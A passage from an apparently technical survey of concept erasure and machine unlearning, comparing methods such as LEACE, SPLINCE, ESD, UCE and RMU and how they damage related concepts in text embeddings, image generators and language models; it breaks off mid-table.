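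"Least change" means that, among all maps of the form Px + b that achieve linear guardedness, LEACE has the smallest average squared distance between the old and new vectors. The same map is optimal for every distance that comes from an inner product, so giving some directions more weight than others doesn't change the answer. But the guarantee doesn't apply to each vector separately, and in the example LEACE moves the vector (0, 1) further than the direct projection does. It also doesn't protect other concepts, such as profession, because a small average change can still fall on the directions that encode them.

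In practice, LEACE often does little harm. On the BERT biographies, it lowered accuracy at predicting professions from 79.3% to 77.3%. When Belrose and colleagues erased part of speech, which has 18 categories, LEACE removed 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 and still left the categories partly predictable.

### Erasing a random direction for comparison

Almost any change to a network's vectors makes the network somewhat worse, so researchers compare erasing a concept with erasing something random. Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to erase part of speech at every layer of LLaMA 7B, and the model's prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Erasing a random subspace with the same number of dimensions left the loss at 0.69, so the damage came from what LEACE removed, not from losing dimensions as such. With SAL, a similar method that skips LEACE's whitening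 step, the loss was 3.24, worse than predicting tokens from their frequency alone (2.90). SAL also guarantees linear guardedness, so most of the extra damage it does is probably avoidable.

Comparing concept erasure with the removal of an equal number of random directions is too easy a test. A random direction in BERT's 768 dimensions contains, on average, only 1/768 of the vectors' variance, while a concept's direction may contain much more. A stricter control removes as much squared length, or *energy*, as the erasure does.

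Billa (2026), in *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, used LEACE to erase negation, sentiment and entailment from BERT, and compared the results with an energy-matched random erasure. At layer 11, the distance between the vectors of minimally different inputs shrank by 9.9% for negation, 6.8% for sentiment and 3.1% for entailment, compared with about 0.1% for the random erasure.

Five further tasks provided 11 checks on whether each erasure affected the right abilities, and BERT passed eight. The three failures had different causes:

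- Erasing negation did not noticeably hurt BERT's predictions of "not" and "never" in template sentences. Billa considers the task too easy, since BERT started at 96.3%. A score that high has plenty of room to fall, though, so BERT may simply not need the erased direction for this task.
- Erasing negation slightly improved a test of inference when averaged over the deeper layers, although at layer 6 it lowered accuracy from 59% to 45.7%.
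- Erasing entailment changed the vectors as a whole too much. Billa reports that similarity to the original fell below 0.95 at three layers, but of the three values he gives (0.941, 0.953 and 0.964), only the first is below that limit.

Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, measure how much erasing one concept damages another. They erase the first concept with LEACE and calculate what share of the second's predictability is lost. A random control can't show whether erasing negation, for example, damages sentiment in particular, because a random direction has no special relation to either. They also adjust the vectors before erasure to reduce this interference. Across their datasets and erasure methods, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy (the lowest accuracy for any combination of task label and concept) by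 21.89 points on average, and similar amounts of the unwanted concept remained with and without it.

### Two directions at an angle

How much erasing one concept affects another depends on the angle between their directions. Suppose a developer wants to remove v and keep u, where both are unit vectors and their cosine similarity is ρ. Orthogonal projection removes the part of u that lies along v, which has length |ρ|, and leaves a remainder of length √(1 − ρ²).

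A slanted projection can remove v and leave u unchanged, but it must stretch other vectors. Because it keeps u and maps v to zero, it maps u − ρv, which has length √(1 − ρ²), to u, which has length 1. Any linear map that keeps u and removes v stretches this vector by the same factor, 1/√(1 − ρ²).

| Similarity ρ | Length of u after orthogonal projection | Minimum stretch to keep u whole |
|---|---|---|
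| 0.5 | 0.87 | 1.15 |
| 0.9 | 0.44 | 2.3 |
| 0.99 | 0.14 | 7.1 |
| 1 | 0 | impossible |

When u and v have a similarity of 0.9, removing v while fully preserving u more than doubles any noise or other information along the stretched direction. If u and v point in exactly the same or opposite directions, removing v also removes u.

### Two features on one axis

*Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, September 2026) proves this bound and also tests an extreme form of superposition in small networks. Each network compressed 16 features into a four-dimensional vector and then reconstructed them. Every feature was present in about a tenth of the inputs, independently of the others. The researchers placed two features, A and B, in exactly opposite directions and then tried to remove B.

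They measured detection of B by AUROC, the probability that a random input with B scores higher than a random one without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect. The results are averages over 30 networks.

| Intervention | Detection of B (AUROC) | Squared error on A |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.853 | 0.0203 |
| LEACE | 0.502 | 0.0440 |
| Training B's output to stay near zero | 0.504 | 0.0203 |

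LEACE reduced detection of B to chance but more than doubled the error on A. Given the input distribution, a network that always output zero for A would have an error of about 0.041, so LEACE left no useful information about A.

Training the output avoided this damage because it changed only B's output weights and bias, the constant added to the output. The compressed vectors stayed the same, so they still contained B. Restoring the bias brought detection back to 0.820.

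In a further experiment, Samanta and colleagues let the compression change too, and trained the networks only on the other 15 features. The length of B's contribution to the compressed vector fell from 0.2 to 0.0025, although nothing in this training penalised B's output. B was independent of the other features, so its contribution only added noise to their reconstruction. When they repeated the training with B absent from every input, the length stayed at 0.2.

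Error on the other features fell during this training, so weakening B did not have to damage them once the network could rearrange its vectors. But the removal was incomplete. A linear detector scored near chance (0.508) at finding B in the compressed vectors, while a predictor built from decision trees still scored 0.718, compared with 0.931 before any intervention.

The researchers imposed the opposite directions in most of these networks, but opposite directions can also arise in ordinary training. When the networks learned their own directions, A and B ended up nearly opposite in 13 of 240 runs if they occurred independently, and in 116 of 240 under the setting that most reduced their co-occurrence. The study doesn't establish how common such pairs are in language models.

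### SPLINCE protects a chosen task

LEACE doesn't know which other information matters. SPLINCE, which Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, introduced under the name SPLICE, lets the developer specify a task to protect. Let s be the vectors' covariance with the concept, as before, and t their covariance with the task label. SPLINCE finds the matrix P that changes the vectors least on average while meeting two conditions:

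Ps = 0 and Pt = t.

The first condition gives linear guardedness, and the second keeps the covariance with the task unchanged. Together they give a slanted projection like the one above, but they cannot both hold if s and t point along the same line. When s and t are nearly parallel, the projection must stretch some vectors a lot. Holstege and colleagues acknowledge that SPLINCE can distort the vectors, and it sometimes fails in a model's middle layers.

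They tested it on Llama models completing sentences such as "the plumber wanted that". They wanted to stop the models from choosing "he" or "she" by stereotype while keeping factual gender, such as the difference between "waiter" and "waitress". The table shows the factor by which the odds of "he" over "she" change when a word's stereotype score or factual gender score rises by one unit, so a value of 1 means the score has no influence.

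| Method | Llama 2 7B: stereotype | Llama 2 7B: fact | Llama 3 8B: stereotype | Llama 3 8B: fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.59 | 15.71 | 3.98 | 19.02 |
| SAL | 0.80 | 5.90 | 0.87 | 3.50 |
| LEACE | 0.85 | 12.14 | 0.88 | 7.68 |
| SPLINCE | 0.79 | 24.27 | 0.82 | 13.43 |

All three methods removed most of the stereotype's influence, and SPLINCE kept the most factual influence. SPLINCE also kept the covariance the same, but this didn't preserve the model's behaviour, since the factor for factual influence rose by more than half in Llama 2 and fell by almost a third in Llama 3.

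SPLINCE's advantage can also disappear if a developer retrains the final classifier. Holstege and colleagues proved that SAL, LEACE and SPLINCE then give identical predictions if the classifier is linear and trained without a penalty on large weights. The three methods remove the same directions and differ only in how they transform what is left, which a retrained classifier can undo. The choice matters when the later layers stay fixed, as they usually do in a language model, or when training penalises large weights.

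### When the task reveals the concept

If the answer to a task reveals something about a concept, no edit to the vectors can fully hide the concept and still preserve the answer. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, November 2026) studied this conflict with chest X-rays. In its scenario, a hospital shares internal vectors instead of images so that others can detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. The hospital wants to hide whether a patient has a chest tube, because a tube reveals past treatment. But tubes are used to treat pneumothorax, and in the data, 88% of patients with a tube have a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of patients without a tube.

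Suppose a score is 1 for every patient with a pneumothorax and 0 for everyone else. It averages 0.88 for patients with a tube and 0.11 for the others. Linear guardedness requires equal averages, so an eraser could lower every tube patient's score by 0.77:

| | No tube | Tube |
|---|---|---|
| No pneumothorax | 0 | −0.77 |
| Pneumothorax | 1 | 0.23 |

Both groups now average 0.11, but the score is worse at detecting a pneumothorax, because most patients with both a pneumothorax and a tube now score close to healthy patients. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the score can now be used to tell who has a tube, which was not possible with the original score.

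The paper proves that this is unavoidable. If the task and the concept are associated and the vectors linearly guard the concept, then among patients with the same diagnosis, any linear score that is informative about the task must differ on average between those with the concept and those without it. A similar result holds for nonlinear scores if erasure makes the vectors fully independent of the concept. If every patient with a tube has a pneumothorax and nobody else does, the task and the concept are the same, so erasing the concept also erases the task.

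The proposed method, TC-LEACE, removes the covariance with the concept separately within each diagnosis. It leaves information about the concept that can be inferred from the diagnosis itself. The comparison of methods used 19,237 X-rays and vectors from RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest X-rays. The figures are AUROCs on patients whose data was not used for fitting.

| Test | No erasure | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
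|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting pneumothorax, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Detecting pneumothorax, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Detecting a tube, diagnosis unknown | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Detecting a tube among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

LEACE lowered the linear classifier's score for detecting pneumothorax by 0.176, and 73% of that reduction came from comparisons between a patient with a tube and one without, as in the example. TC-LEACE lowered the score by only 0.042 and hid tubes about as well as LEACE did among patients with the same diagnosis. Neither method hid them well from a nonlinear classifier. SPLINCE didn't solve the problem either, as its results for retrained linear classifiers were within 0.009 of LEACE's, in line with the proof by Holstege and colleagues.

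TC-LEACE looks less private than LEACE in the third row, but someone who knew only the diagnosis would already score 0.886 at guessing who has a tube. Whether that counts as a leak depends on the purpose, and it doesn't if recipients are entitled to the diagnosis. But if a hiring classifier should give men and women the same average score, the developer wants to remove the association between gender and the task, and has to accept lower accuracy as a result.

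The hospital result relies on few cases, since only 170 patients' images show a tube without a pneumothorax. A broader test used four image models and 85 pairs of attributes, such as smiling and high cheekbones, in celebrity photographs. In the most strongly associated third of pairs, TC-LEACE avoided about two thirds of the loss between groups. Across all pairs, most of which were only weakly associated, its advantage was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. He and colleagues could also predict the loss from LEACE using a formula based on the strength of the association and accuracy before erasure. The formula explained 92% to 96% of the variation between pairs.

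### Erasure that improved document search

Erasure can also improve other results if the erased concept was distorting them. Researchers often compare documents by the similarity of their vectors, but these vectors also encode language and source. A German summary of a court case may therefore be closer to an unrelated German summary than to the French summary of the same case.

In *The Medium Is Not the Message*, Fan, Tian and colleagues (2025) used LEACE to remove information about a text's language or source from the vectors of ten models. In one multilingual search, the share of documents whose nearest neighbour was their counterpart in the other language rose from 18% to 83%. They also clustered congressional bills, executive orders and newspaper articles, and measured how well each cluster matched a single policy topic. The match improved for all ten models and every combination of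 sources. In one model, 38% of bills and newspaper articles belonged to their cluster's main topic before erasure and 55% afterwards.

The adjusted vectors also did no worse on standard retrieval tasks with other documents. But the search tests were favourable to erasure because documents about the same events appeared in each language or source, so the erased concept revealed little about the content. If one source wrote mainly about immigration and another mainly about health, erasing the source would also remove some information about the topic. Fan and colleagues note that erasure can distort similarities in content when content and source depend on each other.

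## What happens to related images when an image generator loses a concept?

A text-to-image diffusion model such as Stable Diffusion first passes the prompt through a text encoder, which turns each token into a vector. Cross-attention layers in the network that turns noise into a picture then transform these vectors with a key matrix and a value matrix. The keys determine how strongly each part of the picture responds to each token, and the values determine what the token contributes there. At every step, the network makes one prediction with the prompt and one with an empty prompt, and the generator exaggerates the difference between them so that the picture follows the prompt more closely.

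### Two ways to erase a concept

ESD, a method from 2023, fine-tunes the network to steer away from a concept. Let v(c) be the original network's prediction for a prompt c that names the concept, and v(∅) its prediction for an empty prompt. Grebe, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *GEM*, write the prediction that ESD trains the network to make for c as

v(∅) − γ · (v(c) − v(∅)).

The bracketed term is the direction the concept's name moves the prediction, and the minus sign reverses it. Suppose one entry of the prediction is 5 for an empty prompt and 8 for "horse". If γ is 2, the entry for "horse" should become −1. The word "donkey" probably moves the prediction in a similar direction, so changing the weights to reverse the effect of "horse" is likely to disturb images of donkeys too.

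UCE, a method from 2024, changes the key and value matrices directly. If W₀ is the original matrix, UCE finds the matrix W that minimises

Σ |Wcᵢ − W₀cᵢ\*|² + Σ |Wcⱼ − W₀cⱼ|².

The first sum is over the concepts to erase, and the second is over a list of concepts to keep. This is nearly the same least-squares problem that MEMIT solves for language models, and the calculation takes seconds.

ESD and UCE both map the erased concept to a substitute. ESD uses the empty prompt, with an extra push away from the concept. In UCE, the developer chooses the substitute, c\*, which could be an empty prompt or a broader category, such as "dog" for a breed of dog.

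The second sum in UCE doesn't guarantee that the listed concepts stay the same. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) proved in *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* that a kept concept's output must move at least λ times as far as the target's, where λ measures how much their vectors still overlap after adjusting for everything on the list. Their own method, much like AlphaEdit's projection, allows only changes that leave the listed vectors' outputs unchanged. They erased ten objects from Stable Diffusion 1.4, one at a time. Accuracy on the other nine fell by an average of 2.4 points with their method, 6.7 with UCE and 19.5 with ESD. Their method still lost some accuracy because the vectors that reach the matrix also encode each word's position in the prompt. The ten objects include a church, a golf ball and a French horn, so the test provides little evidence about close neighbours.

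Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, argue that erasure damages related concepts when a method treats the target's identity and the visual structure it shares with other concepts as one signal. They correct the direction they remove by using a small set of concepts that the model should keep. Other methods erase only the part of the image where the target appears. This protects the rest of the scene, but it can still weaken similar concepts, as *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) points out.

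### Close relatives and fragile concepts

Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, measured how erasing one concept affects others. They chose 25 concepts in five groups: dogs, vehicles, instruments, buildings and equipment. For each concept, they generated 500 images and gave them to an image classifier. The score G is the share of images for which the right label is among the classifier's five most probable. The damage that erasing concept e does to concept j is then

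Δ(e, j) = G(j) before erasure − G(j) after erasing e.

Replacing "English springer" with an empty prompt sharply lowered the scores of the other dog breeds, while most of the vehicles, instruments and buildings hardly changed. The other groups showed the same pattern. Erasing one concept could also harm a second more than erasing the second harmed the first. Cosine similarity between two concepts is the same in both directions, so it can't fully explain the damage.

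Images of oboes and bell cotes (small structures that hold church bells) got worse whichever concept Bui and colleagues erased, even an unrelated one such as Taylor Swift or Van Gogh. The original model was already poor at drawing both, scoring roughly 60% to 80% on them and near 100% on most other concepts. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, the concepts affected this way were the bell cote and the projector.

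How local the damage looks depends partly on how it is scored. When Bui and colleagues counted only the classifier's top label, they still found the most damage among closely related concepts, but they could also detect weaker effects elsewhere. They chose the related concepts by how often the classifier listed them for images of the group's main concept, so "closely related" means that the pictures look alike.

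### Choosing the substitute

Bui and colleagues then compared seven substitutes for one concept in each group. The examples below are for the English springer.

| Substitute | Example | Erasure | Damage to other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym | Springer spaniel | Weakest | Smallest |
| Close relative | Clumber spaniel | Effective | Small |
| Broader category | Dog | Slightly weaker | Relatives still suffer |
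| Unrelated concept | Church | Effective | About the same as an empty prompt |
| Empty prompt | | Effective | Relatives suffer badly |

A close relative probably works best because the model's output has to change less. Editing Nishi and colleagues' small transformer likewise did little damage when the edit moved an answer only one place along the ring. But a close relative isn't always an acceptable substitute. Someone who asks for a springer may not mind getting a Clumber spaniel, whereas a developer who has to stop a model from copying one living artist would not want it to copy a similar artist instead.

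Bui and colleagues' method, AGE, automatically searches for a suitable substitute for the erased concept and can blend several candidates. In one test, they erased five objects at once and checked five others. They compared AGE with other methods, including MACE, which combines a closed-form change with a small trained module for each concept.

| Method | Erased objects absent | Kept objects present |
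|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 2.4% | 97.6% |
| ESD | 88.9% | 56.1% |
| UCE | 100% | 49.5% |
| MACE | 97.6% | 72.8% |
| AGE | 95.7% | 95.6% |

The difference between AGE and ESD was less clear when all 25 concepts were erased at once. With substitutes chosen from the 1,000 ImageNet categories, AGE removed only 65.6% of the targets but kept 91.8% of the other objects. With substitutes from a list of 3,000 common English words, it removed 80.2% and kept 73.9%, barely better than ESD's 78.3% and 72.1%. UCE removed 100% of the targets but kept only 0.1% of the other objects, because the model produced almost no recognisable objects after the erasure.

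### Wine glasses, bicycles and wooden birds

In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called SEE to test for three side effects. It covers 79 everyday objects, each with 64 prompts, such as "small red wooden car", that vary its size, colour and material. Erasing "car" should remove all 64 versions and leave everything else intact. They tested six erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and used a classifier and three question-answering models to check the images.

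The first side effect is damage to related concepts. As measured by the classifier, accuracy on everything the model should have kept fell from 92% to 67% with UCE and to between 53% and 58% with the other five methods. Accuracy fell more for concepts closer to the target. After four of the methods erased "cup", accuracy on "wine glass" fell from 91% to between 41% and 47%.

Most of the kept objects are unrelated to the target, so such a large average loss doesn't fit well with Bui and colleagues' finding that damage stays local. The prompts may explain part of the difference. *EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025) tested the same 79 objects with prompts that only named them, and ESD lowered accuracy on randomly chosen other objects from 94.4% to 87.8%. A small red wooden bus is harder to generate than a bus, and Bui and colleagues' findings on fragile concepts suggest that a model first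 loses what is hard for it to generate.

The second side effect is evasion, in which the model still produces an erased concept when a prompt names a specific example of it. After the methods erased "vehicle", prompts for particular vehicles still produced a vehicle in 92% to 95% of images, compared with 96% before. Even for kitchenware and indoor objects, where erasing the category had the most effect, the figure was 57% to 66%. Erasing "vehicle" thus had little effect on images of bicycles, even though erasing "cup" damaged images of wine glasses. A likely reason is that the methods change how the model responds to the word "vehicle", which a prompt for a bicycle doesn't contain.

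Saha and colleagues tried to prevent evasion by also erasing every variant of an object. When they erased all 63 variants of "couch" or "teddy bear" at once, the models still drew couches and bears. Erasing the variants one after another worked better, although two methods still produced something like a couch. They compared the two approaches only on how well they removed the object, so the damage to other objects is unknown. It could be large, since long series of edits do a lot of damage in language models.

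The third side effect is *attribute leakage*, in which a property of the erased object moves to another object. For example, after "bench" was erased, a prompt for a wooden bench and a bird produced a wooden bird. The classifier found the target's attribute on the other object in 35% of images before erasure and in 52% to 61% afterwards. A test that checks only whether the bird is present would miss the leakage.

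### Thirteen concepts as controls for one another

In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) erased ten objects and three art styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4, one at a time. After each erasure, they generated ten images of each of the other 12 concepts and scored them by classifier accuracy and *CLIP similarity*. CLIP is a model that represents images and text as vectors in the same space, and CLIP similarity measures how closely an image's vector matches its prompt's vector.

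| Method | Accuracy on controls | CLIP similarity on controls |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 52.2% | 28.8 |
| STEREO | 52.8% | 29.0 |
| Task vector | 60.4% | 29.4 |
| ESD-u | 70.4% | 30.7 |
| ESD-x | 71.3% | 30.8 |
| RECE | 71.7% | 30.5 |
| UCE | 75.0% | 31.2 |

Gradient ascent and STEREO interfered most with related images. STEREO searches for prompts that bring the erased concept back and trains the model against them. The task-vector method trains a copy of the model to produce the concept more often, then moves the original weights in the opposite direction. ESD-x fine-tunes only the cross-attention layers, while ESD-u fine-tunes the network more broadly. RECE repeats a closed-form edit to remove what remains of the concept after earlier rounds.

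The comparison is fairly even because every method reduced accuracy on the erased concept to below 5% for ordinary prompts. Lu and colleagues give no control score for the unedited model, but its accuracy was 78.0% in another of their tests on the same 13 concepts. UCE therefore probably lowered control accuracy by about three points and gradient ascent by about 26. Gradient ascent did this much damage even though Lu and colleagues limited it to at most 60 training steps to protect the model. The controls are mostly unrelated to the target, so these figures measure widespread damage rather than damage to closely related concepts.

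### What the image scores miss

The 2.4-point difference between the CLIP scores in the table is a substantial part of the usable range, even though it is much smaller than the 23-point difference in accuracy. CLIP similarity doesn't fall to zero when a concept disappears, and it was still between 19.6 and 24.3 for the erased concepts. The score also reflects the whole picture, so a dog of the wrong breed can still match the prompt fairly well.

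A classifier is better at telling breeds apart, but its results depend on its list of labels. Bui and colleagues found that "cassette player" was the top label for only 5.4% of the original model's cassette players, although it was among the top five for 96.6%. Judged by the top label alone, the model could hardly draw a cassette player even before erasure. When Zhang and colleagues treated "tape player" as the same object, the top-label figure was 78%. Counting the top five labels avoids this problem but can hide damage, because a picture that has shifted from one spaniel breed towards another may still be counted as correct.

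Neither measure reflects image quality well. In *Erasing More Than Intended?*, Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025) therefore added scores for visual faults and had one AI model write questions about each prompt and answer them from the picture. The answers can show which part of the prompt the picture no longer matches. In one of their examples, models with the concept "koala" erased could no longer draw a tree kangaroo accurately.

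Another common measure, FID, compares the overall statistics of generated images with those of real photographs, and lower values are better. Wei and colleagues' results for objects show how misleading it can be:

| Method | Target absent | Random objects kept | Similar objects kept | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 5.7% | 94.4% | 94.5% | 42.9 |
| ESD | 89.7% | 87.8% | 74.6% | 34.8 |
| MACE | 98.6% | 91.6% | 79.4% | 43.9 |
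| UCE | 82.6% | 93.4% | 86.0% | 34.6 |

ESD improved FID even though it lowered accuracy on objects similar to the erased one by 20 points. Testing only random objects would also have missed most of the damage from MACE and UCE. The damage was worse for art styles, where UCE lowered accuracy from 67.5% to 39.7% on random styles and from 68.7% to 30.2% on similar ones.

### FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3

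Most of these results come from Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model from 2022. Newer generators such as FLUX have a different design. According to *EraseAnything++* (2026), older methods often remove a concept only partly from FLUX because it has no separate cross-attention layers for them to change and uses a different text encoder.

Closed-form methods can still work if they change the layers that first turn words into vectors. Zhang and colleagues used this approach to erase ten objects from FLUX, one at a time. Their method reduced average accuracy on the target from 90.6% to 1.0% and cost the other objects 0.6 points. UCE left 23.9% accuracy on the target and cost the others 2.2 points. (The paper's text mistakenly gives 23.9% as UCE's loss on the other objects.)

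Erasure damages the kept concepts more when they resemble the target or when there are several targets. Grebe and colleagues erased celebrities from newer models and tested whether the models could still draw other celebrities. In the most favourable comparison, their method kept 74.67% of them, against 16.67% for the previous best method. *Differential Vector Erasure* (2026) removed objects from FLUX three at a time. When the targets were parachutes, bananas and Siamese cats, accuracy on the kept objects was 78% with its own method and 22% to 47% with three others. Averaged over all ten sets of targets, though, its method retained only slightly more than ESD, at 72% against 69%. The two methods differed more in removal, with accuracy on the targets at 23% after ESD and 3% after the new method.

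Some methods still remove a concept by damaging the whole model. In *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026), the pruning method ConceptPrune erased 97.75% of its targets from Stable Diffusion 3, but the average CLIP score for general image generation fell from 25.4 to about 15. The paper's own method, CeFlune, erased 96.83% and lowered the score only to 24.8.

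## How should the tests for hidden damage be chosen?

An altered model can answer every test question correctly and still have lost knowledge that the test didn't cover. How much a perfect score proves depends on how many questions the tester asked and how the tester chose them.

### What a thousand correct answers prove

Suppose a tester draws n questions independently and at random from the ones users ask, and the model fails none of them. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^n, which falls below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n. The tester can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this rule to surgeons reporting series of more than 30 patients without complications. They warned that a complication absent from such a series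 may still occur in the next patient.

For 1,000 questions without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.3%. A service that answers ten million questions a day could still give as many as 30,000 bad answers daily. The limit applies only to the kind of question sampled. A thousand general-knowledge questions provide very little evidence about virology, and 100 templates filled with ten names each may provide little more evidence than 100 independent questions.

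Damage from editing and unlearning often occurs in clusters, which random questions easily miss. Suppose one in 10,000 user questions concerns close neighbours of the target, and the model now fails all of them. A random test of 1,000 questions would miss the cluster about 90% of the time (0.9999^1000), and a 95% chance of hitting it would take about 30,000 questions. Ten questions from the cluster itself would work far better. Even if the model failed only half of the cluster's questions, it would pass all ten only about once in 1,000 tests.

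*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) compares three groups of text: the text to forget, harmless text from the same field, and general text. After RMU removed dangerous biology and cybersecurity knowledge from Llama-3.1-8B, perplexity rose about 10,000-fold on the dangerous text and about 100-fold on the harmless text from the same fields. It didn't change on general text from Wikipedia, so a test that used only that text would have missed the damage.

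They also measure how much the model's sensitivity to changes in its weights has shifted for each group. The *adjacency gap* is the shift on the forget text minus the shift on the harmless text from the same field. For RMU, the shifts were 7.05% and 6.04%. The gap of about one point is smaller than the margin of error on the second figure alone, which was 1.2 points. By this internal measure, RMU affected the harmless text almost as much as the dangerous text.

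### Knowledge holes

Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, looked for damage that standard benchmarks miss. In their definition, a question reveals a *knowledge hole* if it meets four conditions:

- The question is valid and well formed.
- The original model answers it well.
- The unlearned model answers it badly.
- The forget set doesn't contain the answer.

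The last condition separates collateral damage from the intended removal.

Ko and colleagues tested four unlearning methods. RMU had removed knowledge of dangerous biology from Zephyr-7B, and the other three had removed harmful answers about drugs, weapons and similar subjects from Mistral-7B. Those three methods were NPO with training on a retain set, GAKL (gradient ascent with a term that keeps predictions on the retain set steady) and LLMU (gradient ascent plus training on random answers and a retain set).

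A language model wrote the neighbour questions by asking something harmless about each keyword taken from the forget texts. For example, a text about mixing chemicals for a bomb could lead to a question about mixing ingredients in cooking. A filter discarded invalid questions and any that could be answered from the forget set. It kept 161 of 200 questions for the Mistral methods, but only 105 of 1,000 for RMU, whose forget texts came from biology papers full of harmless material. A language model rated each answer from 1 to 10, with 1 usually meaning an incomplete or meaningless answer.

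Ko and colleagues also trained another language model to search for failures. It wrote new versions of starting questions, and the unlearned model answered them. Invalid questions earned nothing, and valid ones earned more points for worse answers, up to 10 for gibberish. Bonuses for variety discouraged the searching model from repeating one successful question. The researchers kept the questions that had earned 10 points, filtered them and removed near-duplicates, which left 75 questions for RMU and 300 or 350 for each of the other methods.

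| Method | Neighbour questions: average score | Neighbour questions: answers scoring 1 | Searched questions: average score | Searched questions: answers scoring 1 | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMU | 7.3 → 3.5 | 38.5% | 5.9 → 1.1 | 89.4% | 53.5% → 51.2% |
| GAKL | 7.3 → 2.3 | 75.2% | 6.1 → 1.1 | 89.4% | 53.5% → 51.6% |
| NPO with retain set | 7.3 → 3.7 | 31.7% | 6.2 → 1.2 | 82.3% | 53.5% → 53.6% |
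| RMU | 7.8 → 4.5 | 45.7% | 7.7 → 1.0 | 98.7% | 58.5% → 57.4% |

MMLU scores hardly changed, although between a third and three quarters of the answers to neighbour questions had become very poor. The damage showed more clearly on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, where LLMU's score fell from 6.7 to 5.1.

The two highest figures, 75.2% and 98.7%, come from different methods, models and forget sets, and they measure different things. The 98.7% is 74 of 75 questions, all of which had already produced gibberish during the search. It shows that the failures recur when the questions are repeated, but it does not estimate how often users would encounter them. Ko and colleagues did not select the neighbour questions for failure, so the 75.2% does estimate a failure rate, though only for questions written from keywords in this way.

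### How much damage does a search reveal?

Scores on searched questions also say little about how severe the damage is. Ko and colleagues repeated the search at three points during unlearning with LLMU:

| Training step | Harmful answers | Neighbour questions | Searched questions | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 54% | 7.2 | 1.7 | 6.5 |
| 600 | 4% | 7.0 | 1.3 | 6.3 |
| 740 | 0% | 3.4 | 1.1 | 5.1 |

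At step 600, the model had lost most of its harmful answers and almost none of its quality on neighbour questions. Removing the last 4% of harmful answers halved the neighbour score. The searched score was close to its minimum throughout, so it couldn't distinguish the mildly damaged model from the badly damaged one. The search was useful mainly because it found failures at step 600 that the neighbour questions missed.

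Some of the questions found by the search are also doubtful tests of knowledge. The reward depended only on the unlearned model's answer, so the search never checked whether the original model answered well. On the Mistral questions, which included "What's the one thing that makes you feel the most alive?", the original model scored only about 6 on average.

Many of the failures look more like broken writing than lost facts. After GAKL, the model began a sound answer on how to wash one's hands and then repeated the word "here". After LLMU, the model was more fluent but changed the subject. Asked how to lose weight, it wrote that "the smell of freedom is so sweet, like sugarcane in Cuba". The topics of the failures also depended on the method. The search found failures in cooking, folklore and history for the three Mistral methods, and failures close to viruses and vaccines for RMU.

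The amount of damage also varies between runs. Ko and colleagues repeated LLMU three times, updating all the weights instead of training only small added matrices as in the main experiments. The average neighbour score after unlearning was 5.2, with a standard deviation of about 2, and roughly a quarter of the answers were very poor. Testing one unlearned model therefore doesn't establish how much damage the same method will do in another run.

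### Repairs that open new holes

Ko and colleagues tried to repair the LLMU-unlearned model by training it on the questions it had failed. Ordinary training raised the neighbour score from 3.5 to 7.5 but brought back 10% of the harmful answers. Training the model to match the original's predictions raised the score to 7.2 but brought back 90% of the harmful answers. The neighbour questions were part of the repair data, so these scores don't show whether other neighbours recovered. A new search still found failures after each repair. The model gave very poor answers to 65.5% of the questions the search returned after ordinary training, and to 15.0% of those it returned after matching.

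They also put failed questions into the retain set and repeated the unlearning from the start. The model then gave no harmful answers, but its average score on the 600 questions from the search that it had trained on rose only from 1.1 to 2.2. The share of very poor answers to neighbour questions fell from 38.5% to 8.1% in the first round, rose to 65.2% in the second and fell to 27.6% in the third. In every new search, at least 87% of the answers to the questions it found were very poor.

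Ko and colleagues conclude that repairs create new holes. The second round is some evidence of this, but chance could explain part of the swing, given how much the repeated runs differed. The failed questions also replaced 700 of the 817 general questions in the retain set, which may have left other knowledge less protected. The later searches are weaker evidence because a hole found after a repair may have existed before it. The only way to tell is to ask the pre-repair model the same question.

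### Harmless questions in the wording of harmful answers

*Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to models that take both images and text. It takes patterns of wording from harmful answers in the forget set and reuses them for harmless tasks. In one of its 800 prompts, the user has tried to open a stubborn jar by smashing the lid with a spoon and prying the rim with a knife, and asks for other methods.

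The table gives results for two models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-3B. "Harmful" is the share of harmful requests that the model answered, and "quality" is the average score out of 10 for its answers to the harmless prompts. MMVet tests general ability with images. KL-Min is close to GAKL, and PO trains the model to say that it doesn't know.

| Method | LLaVA: harmful | LLaVA: MMVet | LLaVA: quality | Qwen: harmful | Qwen: MMVet | Qwen: quality |
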